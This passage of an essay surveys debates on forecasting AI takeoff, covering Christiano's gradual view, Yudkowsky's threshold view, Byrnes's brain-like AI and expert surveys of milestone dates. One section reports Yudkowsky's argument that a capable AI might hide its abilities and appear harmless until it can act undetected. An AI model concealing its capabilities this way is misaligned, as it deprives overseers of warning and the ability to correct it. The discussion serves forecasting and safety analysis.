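Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, thinks the order of inventions is much more rigid. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes and disputes its claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. Mechanize points to the Spanish and the Aztecs, whose societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years when they met in 1519. Both had irrigated farming, cities on a grid, currency and the concept of zero. Mechanize also estimates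 that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. If inventions follow that quickly once the conditions are right, a forecaster only needs to estimate when the conditions will be right.

Drago accepts that some inventions depend on others, so that nobody could have built the internet before the industrial revolution, but argues that people otherwise have a good deal of choice. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. Drago argues that they could have used handcarts, in response to the usual explanation that they had no suitable draught animals. The Greeks made a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody is known to have built anything as complex again until the fourteenth century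 AD. Governments can also bring an invention forward, as the United States did when it paid for the Moon landings long before there was any commercial reason to go.

These examples are stronger evidence against a fixed timetable than against a fixed order. The Moon programme changed when people reached the Moon, but its engineers still had to build rockets first. The Mesoamerican case is about an invention that people had but did not use. The hourglass is better evidence of a reversed order than any of Drago's cases. His stronger objection is that Mechanize's claim is impossible to test, because a defender can always say that a missing technology would have been invented eventually. The two-year gap before GPT-4 also comes from a field in which several rich companies were already racing, whereas nobody was racing to build an hourglass.

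The dispute affects what a forecaster should conclude when AI lacks a simple skill. AI companies have focused on programming and research, partly because those skills help them build the next model. AI might therefore take over much of AI research while it is still bad at folding laundry. A forecaster who waits for every easier-looking skill to arrive first may be waiting for skills that companies never prioritized.

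### A precise date from the wrong trend

A forecaster might try to avoid these problems by measuring something that grows steadily and extending the trend. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, parodied this method in his essay *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022). An archive page titled *Katja Grace* reproduces the passage. He was parodying a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, extrapolated when that much would be available, and arrived at a median date of 2052.

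Alexander imagines a scientist in Victorian Britain who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist reasons that a ship as big as the Moon could do so too. The largest ships passed 100 metres in length around 1843 and 200 metres in 1858, when the *Great Eastern* was launched. That is a doubling in 15 years, but the *Great Eastern* was unusually large, so he allows 18. He takes the Moon to be 350,000 metres across, which is wrong by a factor of ten, as Alexander cheerfully admits. Ships must therefore become 1,750 times as long, which takes about 10.8 doublings:

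1858 + 18 × log₂(350,000/200) ≈ 1858 + 194 = 2052

The predicted year depends heavily on the inputs. A doubling time of 15 years gives 2020, while the Moon's true diameter and the 18-year doubling give about 2111. But better inputs would not improve the forecast, because a ship's length is unrelated to whether it can reach space. If the trend had held, the longest ship of 1961 would have measured more than ten kilometres. Gagarin went to space that year in a round cabin about 2.3 metres across, shorter than the Pesse canoe.

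To date an event from a trend, a forecaster needs the trend, a threshold, and a reason to think that crossing the threshold brings the event about. Records of ship lengths supply only the trend. More records would make the slope more certain and the date more exact, but they wouldn't give a reason to think that reaching a particular length brings the event about. Alexander thinks the scientist went wrong by relying on a quantity that is easy to measure when progress depended on fundamental advances, such as learning how rockets work. One reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed dating the first space elevator from the heights of buildings, and added that every part of the calculation would be nonsensical.

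Some real forecasts have had a similar weakness. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, the year by which he expected computers to match the processing power of the brain. Computers reached his figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky, whom Alexander quotes, compares this with reasoning from the brain's power supply. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers learned to supply a computer with that much power.

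Computing power is nevertheless a better guide to AI than length is to spaceflight because, as Alexander argues, developers can make up for a lack of understanding with more computation. In the extreme case, they could rerun something like evolution until it produced an intelligent program. The Victorian scientist makes a similar argument for length, that one could reach space by standing a long enough ship on its end and climbing it. Events have partly supported Cotra. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits her report with predicting the current AI boom and correctly expecting larger models trained with more computing power to keep improving. It also says her central date is no longer plausible, since most estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes her premises as impressively correct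 and her conclusion as twenty years too late.

Moravec's predicted date was too early, and Cotra's now looks too late. Both tracked a quantity that AI needs, but their predictions were off by decades because they had to guess how much of it would be enough.

### Smooth trends and sudden jumps

Progress can depart sharply from its earlier trend even when the trend tracks the right quantity. The research group AI Impacts has looked through the history of technology for discontinuities, or points where some measure jumps well above its earlier trend. One of its cases is the growth of ships, which Alexander used in his parody. *Historic trends in ship size* measures British warships by a traditional tonnage formula based on length and width. The largest jump came with HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two warships with an iron hull and armour plating. Wooden ships had been close to their size limit,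 and the *Mersey*, a wooden steamship smaller than the *Warrior*, was already too large for wood to bear well. AI Impacts considers it plausible that the change to iron caused the jump.

Extending the trend for wooden warships would not have predicted the *Warrior*. But the builders of the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship, had used iron extensively a couple of years earlier, so someone who watched shipbuilding materials might have expected something like the *Warrior*.

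The frequency of such breaks matters to the debate over takeoff. On the gradual view, a weaker but useful version comes before every powerful one, whereas on the threshold view, ability jumps once a system reaches some critical level or gains a missing part. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay that defends a sudden takeoff, concedes that such breakthroughs are rather rare in technologies with a great deal of money at stake. Its exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. This is a short list for the whole of modern technology, but the importance of the nuclear case suggests that a rare break could still matter a great deal.

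The steam engine is a natural example for gradualists. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, Thomas Newcomen had a better engine working by 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Richard Trevithick ran a locomotive on rails in 1804. The early engines wasted most of their fuel but were still worth using to drain mines, so their owners had a reason to pay for improvements. There was also a threshold, because an engine had to be powerful enough to move its own weight before it could work as a locomotive. For the century before that, the distance steam engines hauled trains stayed at zero, but someone could have followed their progress by recording how much coal they burned for each unit of work.

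Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers as evidence against the gradual view. In an exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he says that the brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but that these were not aircraft that "flew but 80% slower". That is true of powered flight, but the Wrights had already spent three seasons flying gliders. Their best glide in 1902 covered about 190 metres and their first powered flight only 37, so someone who measured only distance would have thought they had got worse. By the end of 1902 they had working wings and controls and mainly lacked an engine and propellers, so a well-informed observer could have expected powered flight within a year or two.

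The nuclear pile is Yudkowsky's strongest precedent. He says that an almost critical pile did exist before Fermi's team built a critical one, but only an hour before. An observer who insisted on seeing the weaker version first would have had no time to act on the warning. The discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 had given physicists four years' notice. Some of them saw at once that a chain reaction might be possible, though most people had no idea that anything had happened.

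Yudkowsky's general point is that an earlier system can contain 19 of the 20 insights needed for a later one without having 95% of its ability. This is a good reason not to judge how near an event is by present performance. It is a weaker argument against counting insights, because someone who knew that 19 of the 20 were in place would know that little remained to be found. But people usually learn how many insights are needed only once they have them all.

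Precedents alone can't settle the matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the exchange of analogies "reference class tennis". Christiano's side cites the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, computers and ships, while Yudkowsky's cites Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers. Alexander objects that AI can be compared with so many things that anyone can get the result they want. For example, he says AI will have a hard case like a turtle, which is slow, but will also be dangerous like a tiger, which is fast.

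A comparison is more useful when the two things work in the same way. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten discusses gunpowder and nuclear weapons, which have the same purpose but depend on different physics, so the methods that made gunpowder weapons more powerful did not lead to nuclear ones. Canoes and spaceships also work in different ways. For AI, the corresponding question is whether recursive self-improvement will come from better versions of today's language models or from some other kind of system, and experts disagree.

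### Where the comparison breaks

People built every craft in the table, so the 17 years between the V-2 and Gagarin's flight reflect how fast human engineers could think, argue, build and test. If AI did the thinking, the intervals between craft might be no guide to how long progress would take.

Alexander recounts that Yudkowsky once made this point about Moore's law. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and would cover the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in 20.9 hours. Yudkowsky asked why such minds should still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer hardware. At that speed, the 58 years from the Flyer to Gagarin would pass in half an hour, and the 10,000 years from the Pesse canoe in less than four days.

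Alexander adds, however, that at such speeds inputs other than thought would dominate. Rockets have to be built and test-fired. If half of the 17 years after the V-2 went on physical work that faster thinking could not shorten, even infinitely fast engineers would have needed eight and a half years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* raises a similar doubt about Cotra's prediction that an AI civilisation would probably develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after its rapid progress began. Epoch AI wants people to think harder about what it takes to build such things.

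These physical delays slow software less than rocketry. AI research still needs experiments and training runs, but an improved program doesn't need a factory. If AI made research ten times as fast and everything else kept up, a stage that would have taken human researchers 17 years would last about 20 months. At a hundred times the speed, it would last two months, and an organisation that tested AI systems once a year could miss it altogether. The weaker version would still have come first, as the almost-critical pile did.

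AI might also skip stages. *Foom & Doom 1* proposes that a much more powerful and fairly simple kind of AI remains undiscovered, and that very little research would separate a weak version from a superhuman one. In that case, people might never use an intermediate version, even inside the company that built it. Today's language models would be canoes, and their progress would do little to predict when recursive self-improvement will arrive. The essay's case for a missing kind of AI relies partly on things that language models could not do when it was written, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Those failures are consistent with an undiscovered design, but we would also expect them if language models could eventually do these things and had not improved enough yet.

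## Judging whether weak self-improvement must come before strong

Powerful self-improvement could arrive with little warning through an undiscovered design, or because a familiar design crosses some critical level. In the second case, a system barely able to improve itself one month could do so very fast the next. Almost everyone in this debate accepts that weak self-improvement will come first in some sense, but they disagree about whether it will last long enough, and be useful enough, to show when strong self-improvement will arrive.

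### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the 2008 debate in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Near its start, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and continues until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and sometimes a group of them improves very quickly, but these bursts usually run out. By his count, at most three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

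The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had chosen the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, and understood in detail what its tools would look like. Yet the tools do not seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is similar, its improvements will be spread over many organisations and years, and a forecaster can follow them.

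Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. He stressed what he called recursivity, the speed at which a process's output becomes an input to the next round. A computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier without making the engineer cleverer, whereas AI that improves AI changes the thing doing the improving. He expected a loop of that kind to peter out or explode. When he and Christiano returned to the subject in 2021, he pointed out how very differently a nuclear chain reaction behaves at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and at 1.001. After 10,000 rounds of splitting, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

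Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about such a loop, because human engineers did all the thinking in his loop. But the neutron example leaves out how long each round takes. Christiano has objected that even very weak systems can have a factor above 1, so the interesting question is always about time. At a factor of 1.1, output doubles in a little over seven rounds. That would take about a week if each round lasted a day, and more than three and a half years if each lasted six months.

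### Christiano's argument for an early, weak version

Christiano set out the gradual view in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He argues that a slightly less capable AI will exist before an extremely capable one, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. He adds that the slightly worse AI would still be enormously useful, so people will pay to build it as soon as they can. He reasons that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it.

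AI will therefore speed up AI research slightly before it speeds it up radically. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes an expected sequence in which early coding assistants help a little, systems that can predict good settings for a model help more, and AI researchers close to human level do the vast majority of the work. The early stages would then take slightly less time than expected from human effort alone, and the later stages much less.

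Christiano also argued, in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, that AI will take over the work of improving AI when it becomes about as fast at it as people are. If people had been doubling AI's output once a year, the doublings after the takeover might last six months, then three months, and so on. AI would take over with a doubling time of ten seconds only if people had ignored every slower AI that was still faster than they were.

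If this is right, the gradual view lets forecasters estimate the lead time as well as the order of events, because people can observe the pace of human-driven progress. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took half as long as the last, the doublings would add up to a year, so a forecaster could expect roughly a year between the takeover and whatever limit stopped the acceleration.

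The argument depends on people using AI for research as soon as it helps. Christiano accepts that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI this way and then suddenly started. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year, because a sudden increase in spending can cause sudden progress.

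### The output-doubling test

Christiano made "gradual" testable by tying it to world output, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide. He predicted that output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, which means growth of about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

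The test therefore combines an order with a minimum duration. If growth rose from 3% to 100% within six months, it would pass through 19%, but too quickly for a four-year doubling to occur. The prediction would then fail even though slower growth came before faster growth.

The gradual outcome could still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a world in which AI can replace people in every kind of work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays constant and AI output triples every year.

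| Year | AI output (human output = 1) | Total output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so this world passes Christiano's test. Yet someone who watched only economic growth would see little unusual until year 2, just two years before the one-year doubling begins.

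The dividing line is roughly a tripling of AI output each year. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, total output would first double within a year when AI went from 12.5% of human output to 125%. In the four years before that, AI would have added only about 12.5% to the economy.

AI Impacts applied a general form of the test to history. It looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found such cases only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. So slower doublings have come first for the past five thousand years, including during the Industrial Revolution. But the exceptions fall in the period when people took up farming and built the first cities, one of the few changes comparable in size to the one AI might bring.

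Yudkowsky objects that output depends more on what institutions permit than on what AI can do. He says a vaccine already takes about a day to design, then years to get permission to sell. He adds that AI could not build houses where doing so is illegal, and that a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations is worth almost nothing. He expects output to stay on its usual path until some AI is powerful enough to bypass the institutions. Christiano answers that growth would begin in other industries, such as factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips.

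If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, the test could fail even though AI had been speeding up research for years, for example inside a company whose inventions nobody is yet allowed to sell. Forecasters of recursive self-improvement should therefore watch research first and the economy second. Christiano thinks world output will very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, but he concedes that this sign might come too late to help. Yudkowsky would start to see 10% growth as part of a foom if it happened because AI had helped to quadruple the production of computing power.

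### Why a weak version might give no warning

Yudkowsky accepts that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before AI that is great at it. He complains that Christiano's argument treats "before" as five years before, when it could mean five days. In 2021 he guessed that the gap would be about a month, or possibly an hour.

As Christiano and colleagues state the disagreement, both sides agree that an AI able to foom in two years will come before one able to foom in two hours, but they differ on how long before. Christiano thinks the gap will be years. Yudkowsky doubts that it will clearly exceed two years, and if it doesn't, the faster AI will appear before the slower one has finished. Christiano roughly guesses that the time an AI would need to foom halves every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on his guess the two-year AI would finish more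 than a decade before anyone could build the two-hour one.

Ajeya Cotra added that some systems could never foom, however long they ran, so their time to foom is infinite. As AI improves, that time must at some point become finite. She suggested that Yudkowsky expects it to drop straight to a small number, while Christiano expects it to drop to a large number and then fall steadily. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

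Even if AI progress is smooth, weak self-improvement can come only days before strong self-improvement. Suppose that people improve AI by one unit a year, and that each unit of AI ability adds r further units a year. AI's share of the progress then rises smoothly from zero, so it always passes 10% before it reaches 50%. The time between those two points depends entirely on r. It is about 14 months with r = 0.5 and about four days with r = 50. Christiano in effect argues that r cannot start at 50, because somebody would already have built and used an AI with an r of 0.5.

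Yudkowsky gives several reasons why people might not see weak self-improvement before strong. One is that developers may not use their prototypes for research. He imagines a company that has a strange, powerful prototype but never tried to automate AI research with earlier versions because they weren't useful enough. Another is that a capable AI might hide what it can do. An AI that could conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions would expect to be caught, so it would have reason to do nothing suspicious. An AI that was certain it could conceal everything could act. People would see a harmless system followed by a dangerous one, even though the two had nearly the same abilities.

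He also doubts that investors are as far-sighted as the argument requires. During the 2021 exchange, share prices fell sharply amid the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, weeks after he had read about them in the news. He asked why investment in AI should be early and smooth if financial markets can react so late to public information. Christiano noted that the overall market had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks.

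One reader of the exchange compared Yudkowsky's picture to a steam locomotive with an essential part missing. People can push it at perhaps 1 km/h. Once they fit the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h without ever travelling steadily at 20 km/h. How fast people can push it doesn't predict how fast it will go under its own power. Yudkowsky had used a similar analogy, an electrical device that works as soon as someone attaches its plug, but withdrew it as a bad one. He preferred the example of an AI system that starts working only when somebody tells its developers about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train.

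Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects but not to the best systems in the world, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. He and Yudkowsky agree that a competitor can jump ahead by using a technique that others already know, but they disagree about whether the whole field could be missing a technique that would allow such a jump.

The locomotive also helps explain why both sides can appeal to history. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* separates jumps in an existing trend, which are rare, from a measure's first rise above zero, which happens once for every measure that starts there. The speed of research by people and AI together has a long history, so a jump in it would be unusual. The speed of research by AI alone has been zero for almost all of that history, so its record does not show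 how fast it will rise. A forecaster who tracks only what AI can do without help might therefore be surprised by a change that had been visible in the combined measure for years.

### What the evolution of humans shows

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the whole field is missing a part comes from biology. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, so evolution had time for relatively few changes to the brain. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10% of the impact on the world. Brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to build nuclear reactors. He infers that some small changes to a mind greatly increase what it can do, and that AI developers might come across one.

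Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to produce technology. The traits evolution selects for can change slowly while others change very fast. AI developers, by contrast, will try to make their systems useful at every stage. He thinks an AI at the chimpanzee's stage would look nothing like a chimpanzee, because people would have spent years making it as useful as possible.

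The human case could mislead us in this way, but that doesn't show that the path for AI is smooth. Yudkowsky complains that Christiano gives a reason the old curve might not apply, then returns to smoothness as the default without deriving a new curve. Small changes could still have large effects, even if evolution found them by accident.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's answer by asking whether evolution really had overlooked something simple. He focused on culture, the ability to learn from others and build on what they know, and considered why chimpanzees have so little of it. He put a 45% probability on evolution having overlooked culture, perhaps because language is no use to the first animal that has it, and 40% on culture not being very useful until an animal is good at copying. If each copy of a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the skill passes through about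 ten animals before it is lost, but at 95% it passes through about twenty. A small gain in accuracy can therefore have a large effect, and an AI might show the same pattern even if its developers chose their goals carefully.

Ngo also asked whether developers would do better than evolution. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*, so a whole field can neglect a good idea. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and get other abilities as a side effect, much as evolution did. Ngo thought there was a 50% chance that simple changes could have given animals much better culture, but only a 30% chance that people will keep finding the comparable changes to AI. If Christiano's answer needs both claims to be true and they are independent, its probability is 15%. Ngo still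 moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because he was unsure these were the right questions.

Another dispute is about brain size, and it bears directly on whether anyone can extrapolate AI progress. Christiano thinks humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. He argues that brains had already been growing unusually fast in primates and birds, and that chimpanzees are exceptionally clever animals, so whatever was special about this line began before humans split off, and the human advance continued a trend.

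Yudkowsky replies that elephants' brains weigh three to four times as much as ours. If size were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of their food. He concludes that our ancestors had better algorithms, which made a bigger brain worth the extra food. Cotra objects that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons, and that his argument shows only that algorithms improved somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not that they improved between chimpanzees and humans. He agrees that his model does not require an improvement after chimpanzees. This weakens the case for a missing part, because if most of the improvement came earlier, the last few million years look more like brains growing larger with algorithms they already had.

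The human case is a poor guide to lead times because the estimate depends on where we start counting evolutionary time. Yudkowsky calls ten thousand years an eyeblink in evolutionary time, and so arrives at a warning of about a month. If humans and chimpanzees separated six million years ago, ten thousand years is about one six-hundredth of the time since then. The same fraction of seventy years of AI research is about six weeks. But if we count from the first animal brains, some 500 million years ago, the same calculation gives a warning of half a day.

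Christiano instead points to human prehistory. Brains were growing quickly millions of years ago, culture was developing quickly hundreds of thousands of years ago, and by tens of thousands of years ago it was developing faster still. He believes an observer at the time could have seen the acceleration and known roughly how much time was left. Yudkowsky thinks such an observer would have noticed that hominids still ate only what the savanna provided and that their hand axes were much less impressive than a wasp's sting.

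### Self-improvement may not be the first threshold

In much of the early debate, people assumed that an AI would become very powerful by rewriting itself. Before modern neural networks succeeded, Yudkowsky's best guess was a "seed AI", a program small and clean enough to understand and improve its own code. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), defend the attention that they and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the idea. They say its main purpose was to show that AI could far exceed human ability, when many people denied this. That point did not require self-improvement to come first. A large, tangled neural network might learn to do drastic things, such as developing nanotechnology, before it could understand its own workings.

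In a review of the post, one reader calls this history misleading. MIRI was once called the Singularity Institute, and around 2006 it was seeking money for a long-term project to build a self-improving AI. This objection is about what people at the institute expected at the time, and the main point about neural networks could be right whether or not the objection is correct.

In his discussion with Christiano, Soares distinguished the threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not from the threshold at which a particular AI can improve itself, and allowed for others that nobody has foreseen. He thought the threshold that matters is the one an AI crosses first. In a clean design, that might be self-improvement, but today's networks are not clean. Soares guessed that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes confused these thresholds.

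If he is right, weak self-improvement doesn't have to come before a sudden rise in ability. An AI could become far more capable through better general reasoning while still contributing little to AI research. A forecaster who tracked only that contribution would get no warning of the jump, although rapid self-improvement might follow soon after.

Christiano agrees that AI will eventually improve itself very quickly, but he asked why it should by then be so much better at AI research than at other work. Yudkowsky had once suggested that people are bad at programming because they lack a part of the brain for it, which an AI could have. AI systems now write code in much the same styles and with the same tools as human programmers. Christiano therefore expected AI to reach human level in AI research at around the same time as in many other jobs, after a long period of partial automation.

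He also asked whether anything in present-day machine learning suggests a threshold, or whether the case for one rests on the comparison with chimpanzees. One answer in the discussion was that a method that could produce a good AI astrophysicist would very likely also produce a good AI biochemist, so abilities should arrive in large groups. That would make the change broad but not necessarily sudden, since a system could improve slowly at all the sciences together.

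### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers the most direct challenge to forecasts based on language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that a still-undiscovered kind of AI, one that works more like the human brain, will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to far beyond human ability after 0 to 30 person-years of research. Thirty person-years is two years of work for fifteen researchers, or under four months for a hundred. Byrnes says that the scenario *AI 2027*, which starts from language models, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. He expects the transition to take two years at most, and possibly no time at all, because a single training run might take a system the whole way.

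Byrnes's evidence that such an AI is possible is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, repeated about a hundred million times, that nobody yet understands. People have learned farming, science and rocketry with the same brain design. He estimates that such an AI could learn to work at human level in perhaps a couple of weeks on something like one gaming graphics card.

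Byrnes expects such a short gap because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful early and then struggle to go beyond what people already know. Brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so it would be unimpressive for most of its development. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more. He thinks anything that could stop a brain-like AI short of superhuman ability would probably have stopped it much earlier, before it could do any useful intellectual work.

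Self-improvement has only a small role in this account. An AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be past the critical stage, and its research would only shorten a period that was short anyway. Language-model milestones would then be almost useless for predicting the date. Byrnes does not use them for his own estimate of probably 5 to 25 years from 2025.

The obvious objection is that someone would have found such a design already. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, and that this pattern is very strong in industries searched as heavily as machine learning. Byrnes's low estimate of the hardware needed strengthens the objection, since it would mean that anyone with a gaming computer could have found the method by chance. Byrnes replied that some simple ideas are just hard to find, and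 gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize.

Byrnes also considers the objection that language models will discover brain-like AI themselves. He expects them to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine or a programming library. If they are more than that, progress in language models is relevant to predicting when brain-like AI will arrive, because it speeds up the discovery even if the two systems have nothing else in common.

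A third objection, which follows Christiano's reasoning about weak versions, is that developers could make up for a brain-like AI's faults before it reached human level by making it larger, running it faster and running more copies, so it would be useful early. Byrnes answers that a slow takeoff needs a specific obstacle that takes a long time to remove but still lets the AI do impressive things in the meantime, and he can't think of one. This is a fair challenge, but few people could have named the obstacles for language models before anyone had built them. In July 2026 Byrnes added that language models have improved through a long series of steps largely because they depend on data and computing power, and he does not expect brain-like AI to share that dependence.

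Byrnes's prediction is hard to test early because, if it is right, nothing impressive will happen until shortly before the end. His claim about language models is easier to check. He says they will never carry out a project such as founding and running a large company without human help, and he expects people to find out quite soon whether he is right.

### Observations that would favour each view

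| Observation | View it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the whole of AI research 10% faster, then 50%, then 100%, with months or years between | Gradual | This is the sequence Christiano predicts, and its spacing gives a lead time |
| World output doubles over four years | Gradual | It passes Christiano's test, though perhaps too late to be useful |
| Language models carry out year-long projects without human help | Gradual | Byrnes says they never will |
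| Larger language models stop improving until someone finds a new architecture | Threshold | Yudkowsky named this in 2021 as a sign that humans differ from chimpanzees in kind |
| One new method suddenly makes AI research several times faster | Threshold | The field was missing a part |
| A small team with little computing power overtakes the best language models | Threshold, in Byrnes's version | A simpler and more powerful design existed |

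People would need to agree in advance on what counts. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's proposed test about architecture was a silly bar, because OpenAI had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky meant a change as large as the transformer. Even the transformer may have been less of a break than it seemed, since Christiano believed that the older networks it replaced would have been only about threefold behind with continued small fixes.

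The two sides also differ in how much they predict. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky expected extraordinary events at the end but nothing unusual beforehand, so ordinary progress could never count against him. Soares accepted that he loses some credibility with each small step forward, because Christiano predicts the step more confidently than he does.

Suppose a forecaster starts out equally confident in the gradual view, which gives a 95% chance of smooth progress in any year, and the threshold view, which gives 80%. One smooth year would raise her confidence in the gradual view only from 50% to 54%, and five in a row would raise it to 70%. A sudden jump in the sixth year, which has a 5% chance under the gradual view and 20% under the threshold view, would lower it to 37%.

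## Checking in what order AI capabilities have arrived

Many forecasts of AI milestones are now old enough to check, so we can test directly whether the milestones come in a predictable order and on predictable dates.

### Why human difficulty misleads

Moravec argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that AI often acquires skills people find hard before skills they find easy. Computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are slow at it, so it looks harder than it is. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about fifteen years before neural networks became good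 at naming the objects in photographs.

The paradox is easy to overstate because people rarely remark on the tasks that don't fit it, such as adding two numbers, which is easy for both people and computers, or running a company, which is hard for both. Human difficulty is therefore an unreliable guide to the order in which AI capabilities arrive, and reversing it would be unreliable too. The order also depends on how much training data exists, whether a computer can check the answers, and what companies choose to work on.

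### The order that AI researchers predicted

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. Each respondent estimated dates for a few of 32 milestones, chosen at random, so some milestones had as few as 24 estimates. In the combined forecast, AI had a 50% chance of being better than people at translation by 2024, writing school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027, retail work by 2031, writing bestselling books by 2049 and surgery by 2053.

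Respondents expected machines to be able to do the job of AI researcher much later. Grace and colleagues split the forecasts by where respondents took their first degree. The median forecast was 80 years away for those from Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America, or between 2096 and 2140. Yet the respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance by 2061 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These dates are hard to reconcile, because AI research is one of those tasks.

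Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the team wrote to people who had published in six venues, at 18,459 working addresses, offered them $50 each, and got replies from 15%. It collected about 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The table's figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

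| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that AI can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

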